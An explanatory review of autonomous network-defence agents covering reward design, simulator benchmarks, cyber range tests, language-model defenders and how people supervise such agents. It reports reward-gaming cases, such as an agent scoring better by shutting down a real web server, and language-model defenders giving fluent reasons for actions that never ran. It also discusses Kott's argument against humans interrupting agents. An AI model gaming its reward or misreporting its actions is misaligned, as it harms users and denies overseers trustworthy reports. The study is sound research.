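The workshop report's simple example, AGENTX, shows how easily a reward can go wrong. Alessandro Guarino, Jana Komárková and James Rowell designed it to protect a cloud service with web, application and database servers. It manages honeypots that draw attackers away from the real servers, and it can call for help from people or other agents. Its reward is

R = a × (honeypot events ÷ security events) + b × (change in resources ÷ total resources) + c × (justified calls ÷ false calls)

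Honeypot events are attacks on the decoys, and security events are attacks on real servers that the intrusion detector has flagged. The change in resources is negative when the agent uses computing capacity, for instance to start a honeypot, and positive when it frees some. The total is the capacity available at the time, so the penalty for starting a honeypot is small when plenty of capacity is free. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each term.

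Suppose all three are 1 and the agent records 30 attacks on honeypots and 10 on real servers. It uses 20 of 100 available units of capacity and makes four justified calls and two false ones. Its reward is 30/10 − 20/100 + 4/2, or 4.8. The other rows in the table change one thing at a time.

| What changes | Reward | Are the real servers better off? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | – |
| The agent makes no false calls | Undefined (4 ÷ 0) | No worse off |
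| Nobody attacks a real server | Undefined (30 ÷ 0) | Yes |
| A more tempting honeypot attracts 60 attacks; real servers still suffer 10 | 7.8 | No |
| The service attracts more attackers: 90 attacks on honeypots, 20 on real servers | 6.3 | No, attacks on them have doubled |
| The intrusion detector misses half of the attacks on real servers | 7.8 | No |
| The agent sends each justified call three times | 8.8 | No |
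| The agent switches off a real web server, which frees 40 units and cuts attacks on real servers to 6 | 7.2 | The website is down |

So the formula fails when the agent does its job perfectly. Adding 1 to each denominator would fix the division by zero but not the problems in the other rows. The last row is the most worrying, because stopping real servers is one of AGENTX's optional actions and no term in the reward counts the customers who need them.

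A safer formula would subtract points for harm, for instance one for each hour that an intruder controls a real server, one for each hour of lost service and a fraction of a point for each false call. This formula is always defined, and extra attacks on a honeypot earn nothing unless they keep intruders off the real servers. But calculating the reward requires knowing when a server is compromised. Guarino, Komárková and Rowell propose a test network that would make this easier, because its operators generate all the legitimate traffic and can treat everything else as an attack. On a live network nobody has that knowledge, so the agent couldn't calculate the reward there.

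AGENTX was a teaching example, and its designers kept it simple. Its reward fails because it measures things associated with good defence (busy honeypots, justified calls) but not the condition of the servers. More carefully built rewards can have the same fault.

### Fewer points, better defenders?

CAGE-2's reward penalises the agent for compromised machines and for restoring them. Each turn, a lost server carries the same penalty as ten lost users' computers, and a restoration carries that penalty once. Restoring a user's computer therefore takes ten turns to make up for its own penalty, so near the end of an episode the agent may score better by leaving the intruder there, whereas a real network has no final turn.

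Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether agents learn better from "sparse" rewards, which are zero except in a few situations, than from "dense" ones, which change with many details of the network's state. They used MiniCAGE and a more abstract simulator called Yawning Titan, in which the attacker moves along a chain of 2 to 50 machines and its attacks never fail. They trained 25 agents for each combination of settings and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

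Agents can't be compared by their own rewards, since each group was trying to maximise a different one. Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines, including those that the usual reward misses. If two machines are already compromised and the attacker takes a third during a turn, but the defender recovers it before the turn ends, a simulator that checks only at the end counts two, while their score uses the higher figure, three.

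The table gives the average number of compromised machines per turn for agents trained with PPO, so lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures are for agents that could place decoys.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 when the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| +1 when clean, −1 in the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 in the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
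| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Penalties for compromised machines and for actions (the standard reward in MiniCAGE) | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In MiniCAGE, a network still counts as "clean" if the attacker holds only its starting position among the users' computers. The worst outcome is the loss of every machine in Yawning Titan, and disruption of the operational server in MiniCAGE.

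The first two rewards did much better in Yawning Titan. On the 50-machine network, when the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents trained with each of these rewards found the best possible policy, while none trained with dense rewards did. Penalising only disaster worked badly, probably because an agent that learns to avoid disaster then gets no signal to help it improve further.

The results in MiniCAGE are less clear. Agents rewarded only for a clean network did better than those given the standard reward by about a tenth of a machine, and their worst episodes were worse. They let the attacker gain full control of far fewer important machines. In the enterprise subnet, this happened about once per episode on average, compared with 22 times under the standard reward. But the attacker disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. Bates and colleagues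 consider this policy better aligned with security goals, though a factory manager whose production line stops whenever that server goes down could reasonably disagree.

The agents also used Restore more sparingly when nothing penalised them for it, which suggests that designers don't always have to penalise each disruptive action. However, rewarding a clean network works only if the network is clean often enough for the agent to earn the reward. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations begin with the network clean or nearly clean. AICA's designers assume that malware is already on board, so an agent trained from that starting point might go a long time without any reward.

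The order of moves also had a large effect. When it varied, so that the attacker sometimes acted twice before the defender could respond, defenders trained with the best reward left an average of 18 machines compromised on the 50-machine network, and those trained with dense rewards left more than 31. Results from simulators with a fixed order of moves are probably too optimistic.

### Building a better training ground

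*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the advice of 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments who met online in November 2025 to discuss how to build these simulators. They think turning a particular network's defence into a task that an agent can usefully learn is a bigger obstacle than the learning algorithms.

They divide the difference between training and reality into two gaps. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how designers translate the network into observations, actions, turns and rewards. A perfect copy of a company's network would close the virtualisation gap, but an agent trained on it with AGENTX's reward could still fail.

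To address the virtualisation gap, Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a small version of the problem and checking its behaviour against real software before enlarging it. NASimEmu, for example, lets researchers compare a simulated attack with the same attack on emulated machines. Simulated attackers should vary their methods and adapt, perhaps by training against the defender, and simulated users should produce realistic traffic, including unusual but harmless activity. Language models could simulate both attackers and users.

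Much of the other advice concerns what the agent may know and do. Designers sometimes give it "magic" observations that no sensor could supply, such as a list of compromised machines. Cyberwheel, a newer simulator, avoids this by building observations from the output of existing detection tools. Designers should also remove impossible actions, which waste training time, and let actions take different lengths of time. In a turn-based simulator, restoring a server may take no longer than reading a log. An agent trained that way may restore servers too readily, because its training didn't include the outage that a restore causes.

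Hicks and colleagues also recommend simple, sparse rewards, but this is not independent support for the reward experiments, because Bates and Hicks worked on both papers. Less contentiously, they advise researchers to train several agents from different random starting points and examine which machines each one loses and which actions it uses, since a high reward may only show that the agent is exploiting a flaw in the reward.

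### Should it keep learning once deployed?

Kott and colleagues' architecture report describes three options for an agent in the field. It can stop learning and rely on what its designers loaded before the mission. It can record what it encounters for reporting or later study, without changing its behaviour. Or it can learn fully, so that its policy and even its goals change during the mission.

An agent may need to keep learning because a frozen policy can do much worse when its surroundings change, as Hammar and colleagues' trained policy did when new background processes appeared. An enemy who finds a weakness in a frozen agent can also exploit it repeatedly, on every vehicle that carries the same copy. The NATO group's roadmap therefore calls for a prototype that can recover in "a few self-learning attempts" after the malware's behaviour changes significantly.

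Present methods need far more than a few attempts to learn. At one decision every 30 seconds, the pace of Hammar and colleagues' testbed, 2 million steps would take nearly two years. An agent that begins with a trained policy would need fewer steps, but it would spend most of its time on a real network with no attack to learn from. It would also have to try unpromising actions to see what happens, which is harmless in a simulator but could disable the steering on a moving vehicle.

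The agent would also often misjudge the results of its actions. If it isolates a server and no attack follows, it can't tell whether it stopped an intruder or reacted to a false alarm. Bates and colleagues used an exact count of compromised machines, which is available only inside a simulator. An attacker could also stage events to train the agent to respond badly.

Learning can also make an agent behave differently from the version that was tested. Kott and colleagues note that training changes an agent, so somebody needs a new way to certify it. The same applies to every change the agent makes to itself during a mission. Fifty vehicles that start with identical agents might return with fifty different ones, and investigators trying to explain a shutdown might no longer have the version that caused it.

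Recording during the mission and retraining afterwards seems the best default. Engineers can add the new attacks to the simulator, train a new policy, repeat the old tests and install the new policy across the fleet. The delay is acceptable for a vehicle that returns to base every evening, but a ship at sea for three months may meet the same new attack many times before anybody retrains its agent.

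On such a ship, the agent could still update its facts, such as which programs are installed and how often each sensor raises false alarms, while its policy stays fixed. This carries some risk, because a tested policy may behave in an untested way when its inputs change. The agent could also keep learning about actions whose mistakes do little harm, such as where to place a decoy or which machine to scan first. Isolating machines and deleting files would stay under the frozen policy until the ship reached port.

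## How well do today's agents defend a network?

Results depend on how closely the test resembles a real network. In simulators, the best trained agents prevent nearly all the damage that an unopposed attacker would do. On a test network of real operating systems with simulated staff, trained agents also held the attacker back, but they disabled so many healthy machines that doing nothing would sometimes have done less harm overall.

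### Scores in the CAGE Challenges

Most published comparisons of trained defenders use the CAGE Challenges. As Kiely and colleagues explain, the first two challenges had one agent defend a small company network, and the third had several agents defend a network of drones. Researchers now compare new agents on the fourth challenge, CAGE-4, from 2024, so results from the first three are mainly of historical interest. In CAGE-4, five agents defend a headquarters and two deployed networks for 500 turns. Each agent can observe only its own part of the network, and it receives some false alarms and no alert for some attacks.

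All points in CAGE-4 are penalties, so a perfect score is zero. A team that does nothing scores about −6,600. Researchers usually compare agents with two teams trained by reinforcement learning, because their creators released the trained agents. KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of connected items, has a published score of −194. H-MARL Expert, in which a top-level policy selects a more specialised policy for each decision, has a published score of −130.

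*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* reports that the best entries in the challenge used hand-written heuristics or kept track of earlier observations and actions. In the paper's own tests, agents trained with ordinary PPO and without these aids scored −2,825. Much of the best entries' advantage therefore seems to come from the engineering around the reinforcement learning algorithm.

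Small differences between scores mean much less than they appear to. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reproduced both published scores and examined what produced them. Restoring a machine takes five turns in CAGE-4, and the simulator discards any command that reaches an agent while its previous action is still running. It gives no error message, and if the discarded command was a Restore, it still subtracts a point. KEEP and H-MARL avoid this penalty by checking whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its agents carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes, but the score fell from −136 to −282. Two teams can therefore defend the network identically and finish 146 points apart, far more than the difference between KEEP and H-MARL.

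Even that difference comes mostly from how often the agents restore machines, not from how well they keep intruders out. In the audit's paired runs, H-MARL finished 51 points ahead of KEEP. Of those points, 40 came from the one-point penalty for each restoration, because KEEP restores about 77 machines per episode and H-MARL about 37. Fewer restorations may well be better for users, but the ranking depends on a fixed penalty that the challenge's published reward tables don't list.

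Luck also affects the scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about six points, while the top two entries on the leaderboard are less than five points apart. Scores also vary between training runs: Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program, trained it from scratch three times, and got results ranging from −317 to −190.

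The choice of attacker affects scores far more than any of this. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker that uses the same techniques as the standard one but gains full control of machines faster and spends more of its turns causing damage. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. The audit's figures imply that a simple hand-written rule that could read the simulator's true state would score about −275 against the same attacker. No real defender has that information, but the comparison suggests that the trained agents lose most of their points because they don't know where the intruder is.

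### Moving a policy to another network

Most trained agents can't run on a computer network of a different size from the one they were trained on, because a typical policy is a neural network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs. A policy for CAGE-2's 13 machines has 52 inputs and 145 outputs. Adding a printer would raise the numbers required to 56 and 156. The trained policy has no input for the printer's alerts and no output for restoring the printer, so its owners would have to build and train a larger neural network.

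A new network of the same size as the training network can cause a less obvious failure. The inputs that described the operational server during training might now describe a receptionist's laptop. The policy would still run, but it would protect the laptop as if it were the operational server.

Graph-based policies avoid the problem of size by treating each machine as a node with its own properties and connections. A small neural network performs the same calculation at every node and combines the result with information from neighbouring nodes, a process called message passing. Adding a machine adds a node but doesn't change the calculation.

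*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent* applied this idea to CAGE-4 in November 2025. Its method, TERLA, converts an agent's observation into a graph and compresses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. From these numbers, the policy chooses one of five actions:

- do nothing
- check the machine that seems least compromised
- remove malware from the machine that seems most compromised
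- restore that machine
- place a decoy on it

A fixed rule then finds the target. It ranks machines with both process and network connection alerts as most compromised, followed by those with only process alerts and those with only connection alerts.

TERLA also changes the training. The agent receives no new observation until its current action has finished, and its reward depends only on its own part of the network. The paper compared several teams over 100 episodes each:

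| Defenders | Average score | Penalties avoided, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −6,650 | 0% |
| PPO with only TERLA's training changes | −6,300 | 5% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Ordinary PPO, a separate agent for each segment | −2,825 | 58% |
| TERLA, a separate agent for each segment | −2,773 | 58% |
| TERLA, copies of one agent in every segment | −2,048 | 69% |

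Copies of one TERLA agent did better than five specialist agents, perhaps because the single agent learned from experience in every segment. The TERLA agents also acted on only 6 to 7 per cent of turns, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO, so they should disrupt users less.

This is still modest generalisation. The agent defended segments with up to 16 machines and one with up to 48, but it had trained on all of them. The result shows that one policy can cope with different sizes and layouts, but doesn't show that it would work in a company new to it. The agent also scored far below KEEP. Its targeting rule depends entirely on alerts, so a compromised machine that raises none counts as one of the healthiest.

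### Two hours on a network of 37 machines

On a cyber range, the alerts come from real software, including software unrelated to the attack. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found only a handful of earlier studies that had tested trained agents on realistic networks, all with fewer than ten machines. Their own network, on a range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency, had 37 virtual machines running Windows or Linux. It represented an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and keeps salary records.

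An automated program called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time, roughly as long as it needed to reach its goals unopposed. Its "Guided" form kept to the machines along the fastest route to the payroll server, while its "Exploratory" form chose targets more randomly and had more techniques available. In some sessions, simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites. A simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other people's machines, which an intruder might also do.

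Every 30 seconds, a program collected new alerts from the monitoring software and translated them into facts about particular machines, such as an attempt to exploit a weakness on the file server. The defender could then wait, switch off one machine, or block traffic between one machine and the rest of the network.

The researchers scored both the attack and the defence using ratings from 1 to 5 for each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The payroll server was rated 2, 5 and 5. Once Lore gained administrator-level control of the server, the defender lost 2 + 5 = 7 points at every step. The defender lost 5 points per step for switching the server off and 2.5 for blocking its traffic. A two-hour session has 240 steps, so the defender would lose 1,200 points by keeping the server off throughout.

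Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and another followed a fixed rule, disabling or blocking a machine at every sign of an attack on it. The other two were graph-based policies trained in the MAL Simulator, with no further training on the range. Unlike TERLA, these policies choose the target themselves. Their input includes each machine's type, ratings, connections and alerts, but not its name, so they can treat a new laptop like any other.

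One of the two trained agents always received perfect alerts during training. The other trained with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of a missed detection for each kind of attack step. Five people with experience of analysing logs also attempted the task, using a monitoring dashboard and the same two defensive actions. Three faced the Guided attacker and two faced the Exploratory one.

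The table gives the average costs with simulated employees present. Lower is better, and totals may differ by a point because of rounding.

| Defender | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack | Guided: defence | Guided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
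| Trained on perfect alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Trained on faulty alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Every active defender reduced the harm from the attack, and among the automated ones, the agent trained on perfect alerts reduced it the most. But against the Guided attacker, that agent's defensive actions caused as much disruption as keeping nearly ten top-rated machines switched off for the full two hours. Overall, the agent did worse than the fixed rule against both attackers, with or without simulated employees. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can beat the rule, but only the agent trained on faulty alerts did so.

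Training with errors seems to have led that agent to wait more often, on 94 per cent of steps compared with 85 per cent for the agent trained on perfect alerts. It might have learned to wait even more often if its simulator had produced as many false alarms as the range did. With no attacker present on the range, the chance of a false alert for each attack step averaged 1.7 per cent at each step without simulated employees and 3.3 per cent with them. The agent's results also varied widely. Against the Exploratory attacker with employees present, its total cost had a standard deviation of 4,745, more than half the average.

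Doing nothing beat every automated defender against the Guided attacker, because Lore took over few valuable machines on its way to the payroll server. On the averages in the table, harm from that attack would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the better trained agent was worth using. The result depends heavily on the employees, whose ordinary work raised that agent's total by 80 per cent and roughly doubled the totals of the other two active agents. Without the employees, the agent's total was 3,214, not far above the 2,904 for doing nothing.

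People coped with false alarms far better than the agents did. Against the Exploratory attacker, they limited the attack's harm about as well as the agent trained on perfect alerts, at less than a tenth of its defence cost. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but even the worst individual total (3,497) was well below every active agent's average when employees were present.

The test suited human defenders, though, because a slow attack gave them time to investigate. We can learn little from it about defending against an intruder who spreads within half an hour, when an agent's speed should matter most. The test also favoured the agents in one way, because every scored session was meant to contain an attack. When there is no attack, disabling a machine does harm and brings no benefit.

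Nyberg and colleagues also varied the network by randomly removing machines from a set of three, which had no significant effect on any defender's results. This only weakly supports the graph-based approach, because none of the three machines was on the Guided attacker's route and the rest of the network stayed the same.

### What went wrong on the range

Some of the most useful findings are mistakes the researchers describe in an appendix. They first gave the agents an action that removed compromised user accounts, but Lore usually took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine. The original blocking action also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer observe it. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, although the software recorded them as successful.

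The simulated employees also caused trouble by repeatedly restarting machines that the defender had shut down. The researchers removed the employees' permission to switch machines on, but real employees would probably restart their computers too if they went off without explanation.

In some early rounds, a fault prevented Lore from attacking properly, and the researchers assumed that the defenders were blocking it. They noticed the fault only by comparing the results with those of the agent that did nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to check that Lore was working. They also discovered too late that the machine where Lore started had no monitoring software, so no defender could see what happened there or remove the intruder completely.

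A simulator can include problems like these only if its designer thinks of them. The trained policies ran on real operating systems without retraining and reduced the harm from attacks, but they were worse than in the simulator at deciding when an alert justified an interruption.

### Agents that use language models

A language model has read a great deal about computer security before anyone connects it to a network, so a defender built on one doesn't have to learn from millions of simulated turns. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* tested such agents in CAGE-4. At each turn, the agent works as follows:

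1. Software turns the observation into text. The text lists any suspicious events, the agent's last action and its result, and messages from the other defenders.
2. The software sends this text to the model with standing instructions, which describe the role of a security expert, define the available actions and give examples.
3. The model returns one action and a reason for it.
4. The software passes the action to the simulator. If it can't interpret the answer, the agent does nothing that turn.

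The wording of the instructions matters. In CAGE-4, "Remove" means deleting malicious processes, but when the instructions didn't define it, the model interpreted it as disconnecting a machine. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* follows much the same cycle on a cyber range, using real logs and tools.

In a 2025 study, a team of agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 across several attackers, while a team based on KEEP, a trained policy, averaged a better −493. The language-model team did worse than no defence against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting critical services. But the study used small models that are now well out of date and ran only two episodes per experiment. The language models were also not given the scoring rules, which KEEP had trained on. These results support using a trained policy for a fixed game with known scoring, but they are poor evidence about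 what current models can do.

Experiments with the language-model team took 4,705 seconds, about 104 times as long as the 45 seconds for the trained team. That makes large-scale testing slow, but each decision takes only a second or two on average. This delay would hardly matter on a network where the defender acts every 30 seconds, as in the Swedish test. Delay could matter a lot if the agent used a larger model that reasoned for several minutes.

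**Consistency.** The language-model team's scores varied about five times as much in points as the other team's, but both teams' scores varied by about a fifth of their averages. Language models also choose partly at random unless their operators turn the randomness down. Trained policies can avoid this by always taking the most probable action, as those in the Swedish test did, but doing so can lower their scores. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −552 when Rice and colleagues made it choose this way.

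**Explanation.** The language-model agent gives a reason for every action, which a trained policy can't do. These reasons often sound like a competent analyst's. In one episode, 101 of its 499 reasons concerned a decoy that it was still setting up, and it ordered an inspection in the meantime. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any command given during the setup. The researchers hadn't given the model the option to wait, so it kept justifying actions that never happened. In other cases, it attributed a colleague's warning to the wrong agent or changed the meaning of an action. An analyst could catch these errors by checking the logs, but might miss them by reading only the reasons.

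### Writing the commands as well

In CAGE-4, the agent only chooses from a short list of actions. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents write real commands for firewalls, routers, switches and Linux machines. The system works from a report of an attack rather than against a live intruder. It changes the configuration of an emulated network, then repeats the attack to find out whether the change helped.

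COHORT divides the work among several agents, all using GPT-5.4 mini. One proposes a defence, another writes the commands, and a critic reviews them and can ask for corrections. The researchers tested the system on three networks with four kinds of attack, including ransomware and data theft. A change counted as a success if fewer of the attack's steps worked and the compromised machine could still reach another local machine and a website.

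By this standard, 46.7 per cent of the team's changes succeeded, compared with 38.6 per cent when the critic's advice went unused and 10.7 per cent when a single agent did everything. But the critic's advice also doubled the share of changes that broke one of the two connections, to about 12 per cent.

Each attempt by the full team cost 47 cents and took about two minutes, while an attempt by the single agent cost 9 cents and took one minute. Counting failed attempts, a successful change cost roughly $1.00 with the team and $0.84 with the single agent, but would take the team about four and a half minutes and the single agent more than nine. Trained policies are much cheaper to run. Nyberg and colleagues ran theirs on an ordinary computer with no separate graphics card, although someone first had to build a simulator and train the policies.

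Success rates varied widely with the kind of defence. Restricting which programs an account could run succeeded 82 per cent of the time, in a small sample of 39. Broader measures to harden individual machines succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Filtering traffic at network devices succeeded in only 6 per cent of 139 attempts. The filtering commands were usually valid, but the agents often put a rule on the wrong device or placed a block after a rule that had already allowed the traffic.

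This is a serious weakness for a live defender, because containment often means blocking traffic. The agents in the Swedish test avoided this problem because the researchers had written the blocking command in advance, and the agents only chose the machine. For urgent containment, it would make sense to give a language model similar prepared commands and let it write its own only when there is time to test them.

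COHORT's success rate probably also overstates its usefulness. Some of its changes removed permission to run OpenSSL, a common encryption tool. Such a change could pass both connection checks but break a backup script that needs the tool. A change could also count as a success for stopping one step of an attack, even if the attack still reached its goal. Frydman and colleagues also tested the combined effect of several changes. After about four accepted changes, the share of successful attack steps had fallen by about 52 percentage points, and further changes helped little.

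### Longer tests and cleverer attackers

None of these experiments shows that an agent can defend a working network for months against an attacker who studies it and adapts. The Swedish sessions lasted two hours, and a CAGE-4 episode lasts 500 turns. COHORT repeats a fixed attack and excludes attackers who change their plans in response to a defence. NATO's 2022 exercise had human attackers, but the prototype there mostly gave advice. Rice and colleagues say they know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

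The experiments also leave out long periods without an attack. An agent defending an office network might go months between real intrusions while employees install programs, change jobs and replace their laptops. To judge whether the agent was worth having, its owners would need to know how many healthy machines it disabled in that time and how quickly someone got them working again.

These studies also don't compare a current language model, a trained policy and experienced analysts on the same network with the same tools. The most informative comparison would use a fast attacker, because the people in the Swedish test won by telling false alarms from real ones, and the test didn't measure how well they would have done with five minutes instead of two hours.

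## How would it work with people and with other agents?

In the Swedish test, people disrupted the network far less than the trained agents did, but the people had two hours to work, and an agent can act within seconds. A team could combine a person's judgement with an agent's speed, though how well this works depends largely on when the person gets involved.

### Approving, interrupting or setting goals

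A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when something seems wrong, or set its goals beforehand and review its behaviour afterwards. These roles make very different demands:

| The person's role | Time | Attention | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The attack continues until the person answers | One decision per request, with many requests at once during an attack | A working link in both directions whenever the agent wants to act |
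| Watches and can interrupt | No delay, but the person has to step in before the action does harm | Constant, even through months without an attack | Live reports from the agent, and a stop order that arrives within seconds |
| Sets goals and reviews afterwards | No delay during the attack; hours or days of work before and after | Concentrated, at a time the person chooses | Occasional, to load new goals and collect records |

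Approving every action an agent proposes would take up much of a supervisor's day. The better trained agent in the Swedish test acted on about 6 per cent of its 30-second steps, which is roughly seven times an hour. If a supervisor needed two minutes to check each request, one network would take up about 14 minutes of every hour, so one person working without a break could cover at most four networks. Designers could instead require approval only for a few severe actions, such as deleting data.

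In an example from the architecture report by Kott and colleagues, an agent has a suspicious program running in an isolated space and asks the command node whether to delete it. If an authenticated reply tells it to uninstall the program, the agent checks whether it has permission, and answers that it will or explains why it can't. It then works out which necessary services depend on the program, carries out its plan and reports the result. If no reply comes, the agent decides for itself. An agent that loses its link therefore no longer needs approval, unless designers add a rule that certain actions always require it.

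### Kott's case against interrupting

Kott thinks people who intervened while the agent was fighting malware would probably do more harm than good, though he calls human supervision a natural reaction to a risky machine. He compares the agent to a self-driving car whose owner is riding as a passenger when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The owner can take the controls or let the car try to avoid the collision, and the right choice depends on which is more likely to succeed. Kott favours the car, because the owner has driven less since buying it and is probably less alert and less capable than the software.

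He thinks a person's chances are even worse in cyber defence. Cars were at least designed for human drivers, whereas a network under attack produces far too much information for a person to follow, and events are over too quickly.

An interruption can also do harm by leaving a plan half finished. Suppose the agent has shut down an infected login server and is about to start a clean replacement. A supervisor notices that nobody can log in and orders the agent to stop, which leaves the network without a login server.

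Kott would have people influence the agent earlier and more slowly. Before deployment, designers choose its goals, decision criteria and training examples, and test how it behaves. Once it is running, supervisors observe it and, if they dislike what they see, can change its goals or constraints or give it more examples without stopping it. For instance, if an agent keeps isolating the mechanics' diagnostic computer, a supervisor could add a constraint for maintenance periods and supply examples of normal maintenance traffic.

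Constraining the agent is less disruptive than taking control from it, but a bad constraint affects every later decision until somebody notices, perhaps on every vehicle that carries the same agent. A bad interruption spoils only one response.

### What the crew knows

In cyber defence, the person often has information that the agent lacks, whereas Kott's passenger and car both have the same pedestrian in view. Suppose an agent on a ship concludes that the navigation computer is probably compromised and plans to restore it from a clean copy, which will take ten minutes. The officer on the bridge can't tell whether the computer is infected, but she knows that the ship is in a narrow channel and will reach open water in fifteen minutes.

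Kott's own test is who is more likely to get a decision right. By that test, the officer should judge when the ship can do without the computer. The agent should ask her about that rather than asking her to approve a technical diagnosis.

The agent also often has time to ask an operator. Cutting off an intruder may be urgent, but restoring machines and deleting files can usually wait if the agent has contained the attack. The agent could tell these decisions apart by using the earlier calculation of the harm that waiting would do. Kott's argument is much stronger for the first few seconds of a response than for the following hour. The book that his chapter introduces seems to allow for this, since he says that operators will "oversee, approve or modify" the agent's actions when conditions permit.

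The Swedish test gives the reply some support, because people were much better than the agents at recognising false alarms. However, they were defending the network themselves, and it may be harder to supervise an agent and decide when to overrule it. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 expert teams given the same exercise scenario and orders. It found that AI could greatly speed up defence planning, but that a complex operation still needed people and machines to work together. Planners have time to think, so this result is weak evidence about interrupting an agent during an attack.

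Designers can load some mission information in advance. Argonne National Laboratory says that Descartes, its successor to the NATO prototype, starts with the mission's objectives and balances cyber defence against them. These are the laboratory's claims, not test results. Even if they are true, missions change, and the ship's agent would need the ship's current position in the channel as well as its general orders.

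### Trusting the agent too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. An agent that is usually right encourages it. Suppose 98 of an agent's 100 requests for approval are correct. A supervisor who approves them all unread will be right 98 times, almost as often as a colleague who studies each one. But one of her two mistakes might be approving the shutdown of a hospital's records server.

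Kott's out-of-practice driver illustrates a related problem, loss of skill. He presents this outcome as likely but gives no measurements. If he is right, it would also weaken his own alternative, because an analyst who no longer investigates intrusions will find it harder to judge afterwards whether the agent behaved well, and will probably choose worse constraints and training examples. Regular exercises without the agent would be a sensible precaution.

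Kott expects users to build trust in an agent gradually, by watching what it does over many incidents and working out why. He wants it to report what it is doing, how it decided and what information it used. These explanations help only if they are accurate, and the language-model defenders in CAGE-4 sometimes produced fluent explanations for actions that never happened.

### Four levels of cooperation

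A military platform with a working radio may still be forbidden to use it, because the enemy could locate the platform by its transmissions. In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier propose four levels of cooperation for such conditions. They adapted the levels from a model of how pilots save mental effort, which Thales had tested in an experimental cockpit. They describe this adaptation as the most controversial part of their programme, because human thinking corresponds only loosely to how software works.

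The defensive examples below are illustrations, not taken from the workshop.

| Level | How it works | Defensive example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | The agent acts at once. The operator can't override it and may not hear about it. | It blocks a program that matches known malware. |
| Pre-agreed routine | The operator chooses among prepared responses. If no order arrives, the agent uses a default that the operator already knows. | It finds an altered configuration file and restores the approved copy, unless the operator orders it to isolate the computer. |
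| Joint decision | The agent can't act until it receives information from outside. | It receives an unexpected software update and waits for headquarters to confirm that the update is genuine. |
| Delegation | The agent reports that it can't do a task and passes it to another agent or a person. | The agent on a small sensor sends a suspicious file to the vehicle's main computer for analysis. |

A ship keeping radio silence can still listen, so headquarters can choose a routine by sending a one-way order. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the order doesn't arrive and the agent uses its default. Either way, the operator knows roughly what the agent will do, which is the main advantage of agreeing the routines beforehand.

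The joint decision is the weakest level for cyber defence because malware keeps working while the agent waits, whereas a crew can hold a missile until satellite data arrive. Waiting is relatively safe with the unexpected update, since the agent can leave it uninstalled. For an intrusion already under way, designers would need to add some temporary containment, which would make the decision more like a pre-agreed routine.

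LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier also want messages between agent and operator to be compact. For example, the agent might write, "Steering computer probably compromised. Will cut its link to battle management in 60 seconds unless you object." They recommend developing the operator's display alongside the agent and testing both early, because people change their behaviour in response to the agent and simulations predict this poorly.

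### Handing over to a remote centre

When the link works, a remote centre may be able to take over from the local agent. Kott warns that if both work at once, their actions may interfere with each other. Suppose the agent isolates a server it has classified as infected, and the centre reconnects it to collect evidence. The agent detects the server's traffic and isolates it again. The agent might also mistake the centre's analysts for intruders, since both log in remotely with an administrator's powers.

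Kott calls for a clear handover protocol but doesn't set one out. A workable version might go like this:

1. The agent and the centre verify each other's identity.
2. The agent sends its current beliefs, the actions it has taken and any plan still in progress.
3. The centre names the machines it is taking over. The agent finishes or safely abandons its plans for them, then confirms.
4. The centre regularly renews its control. If the renewals stop, control returns to the agent after a fixed time.
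5. When the centre hands a machine back, it sends a list of everything it changed.

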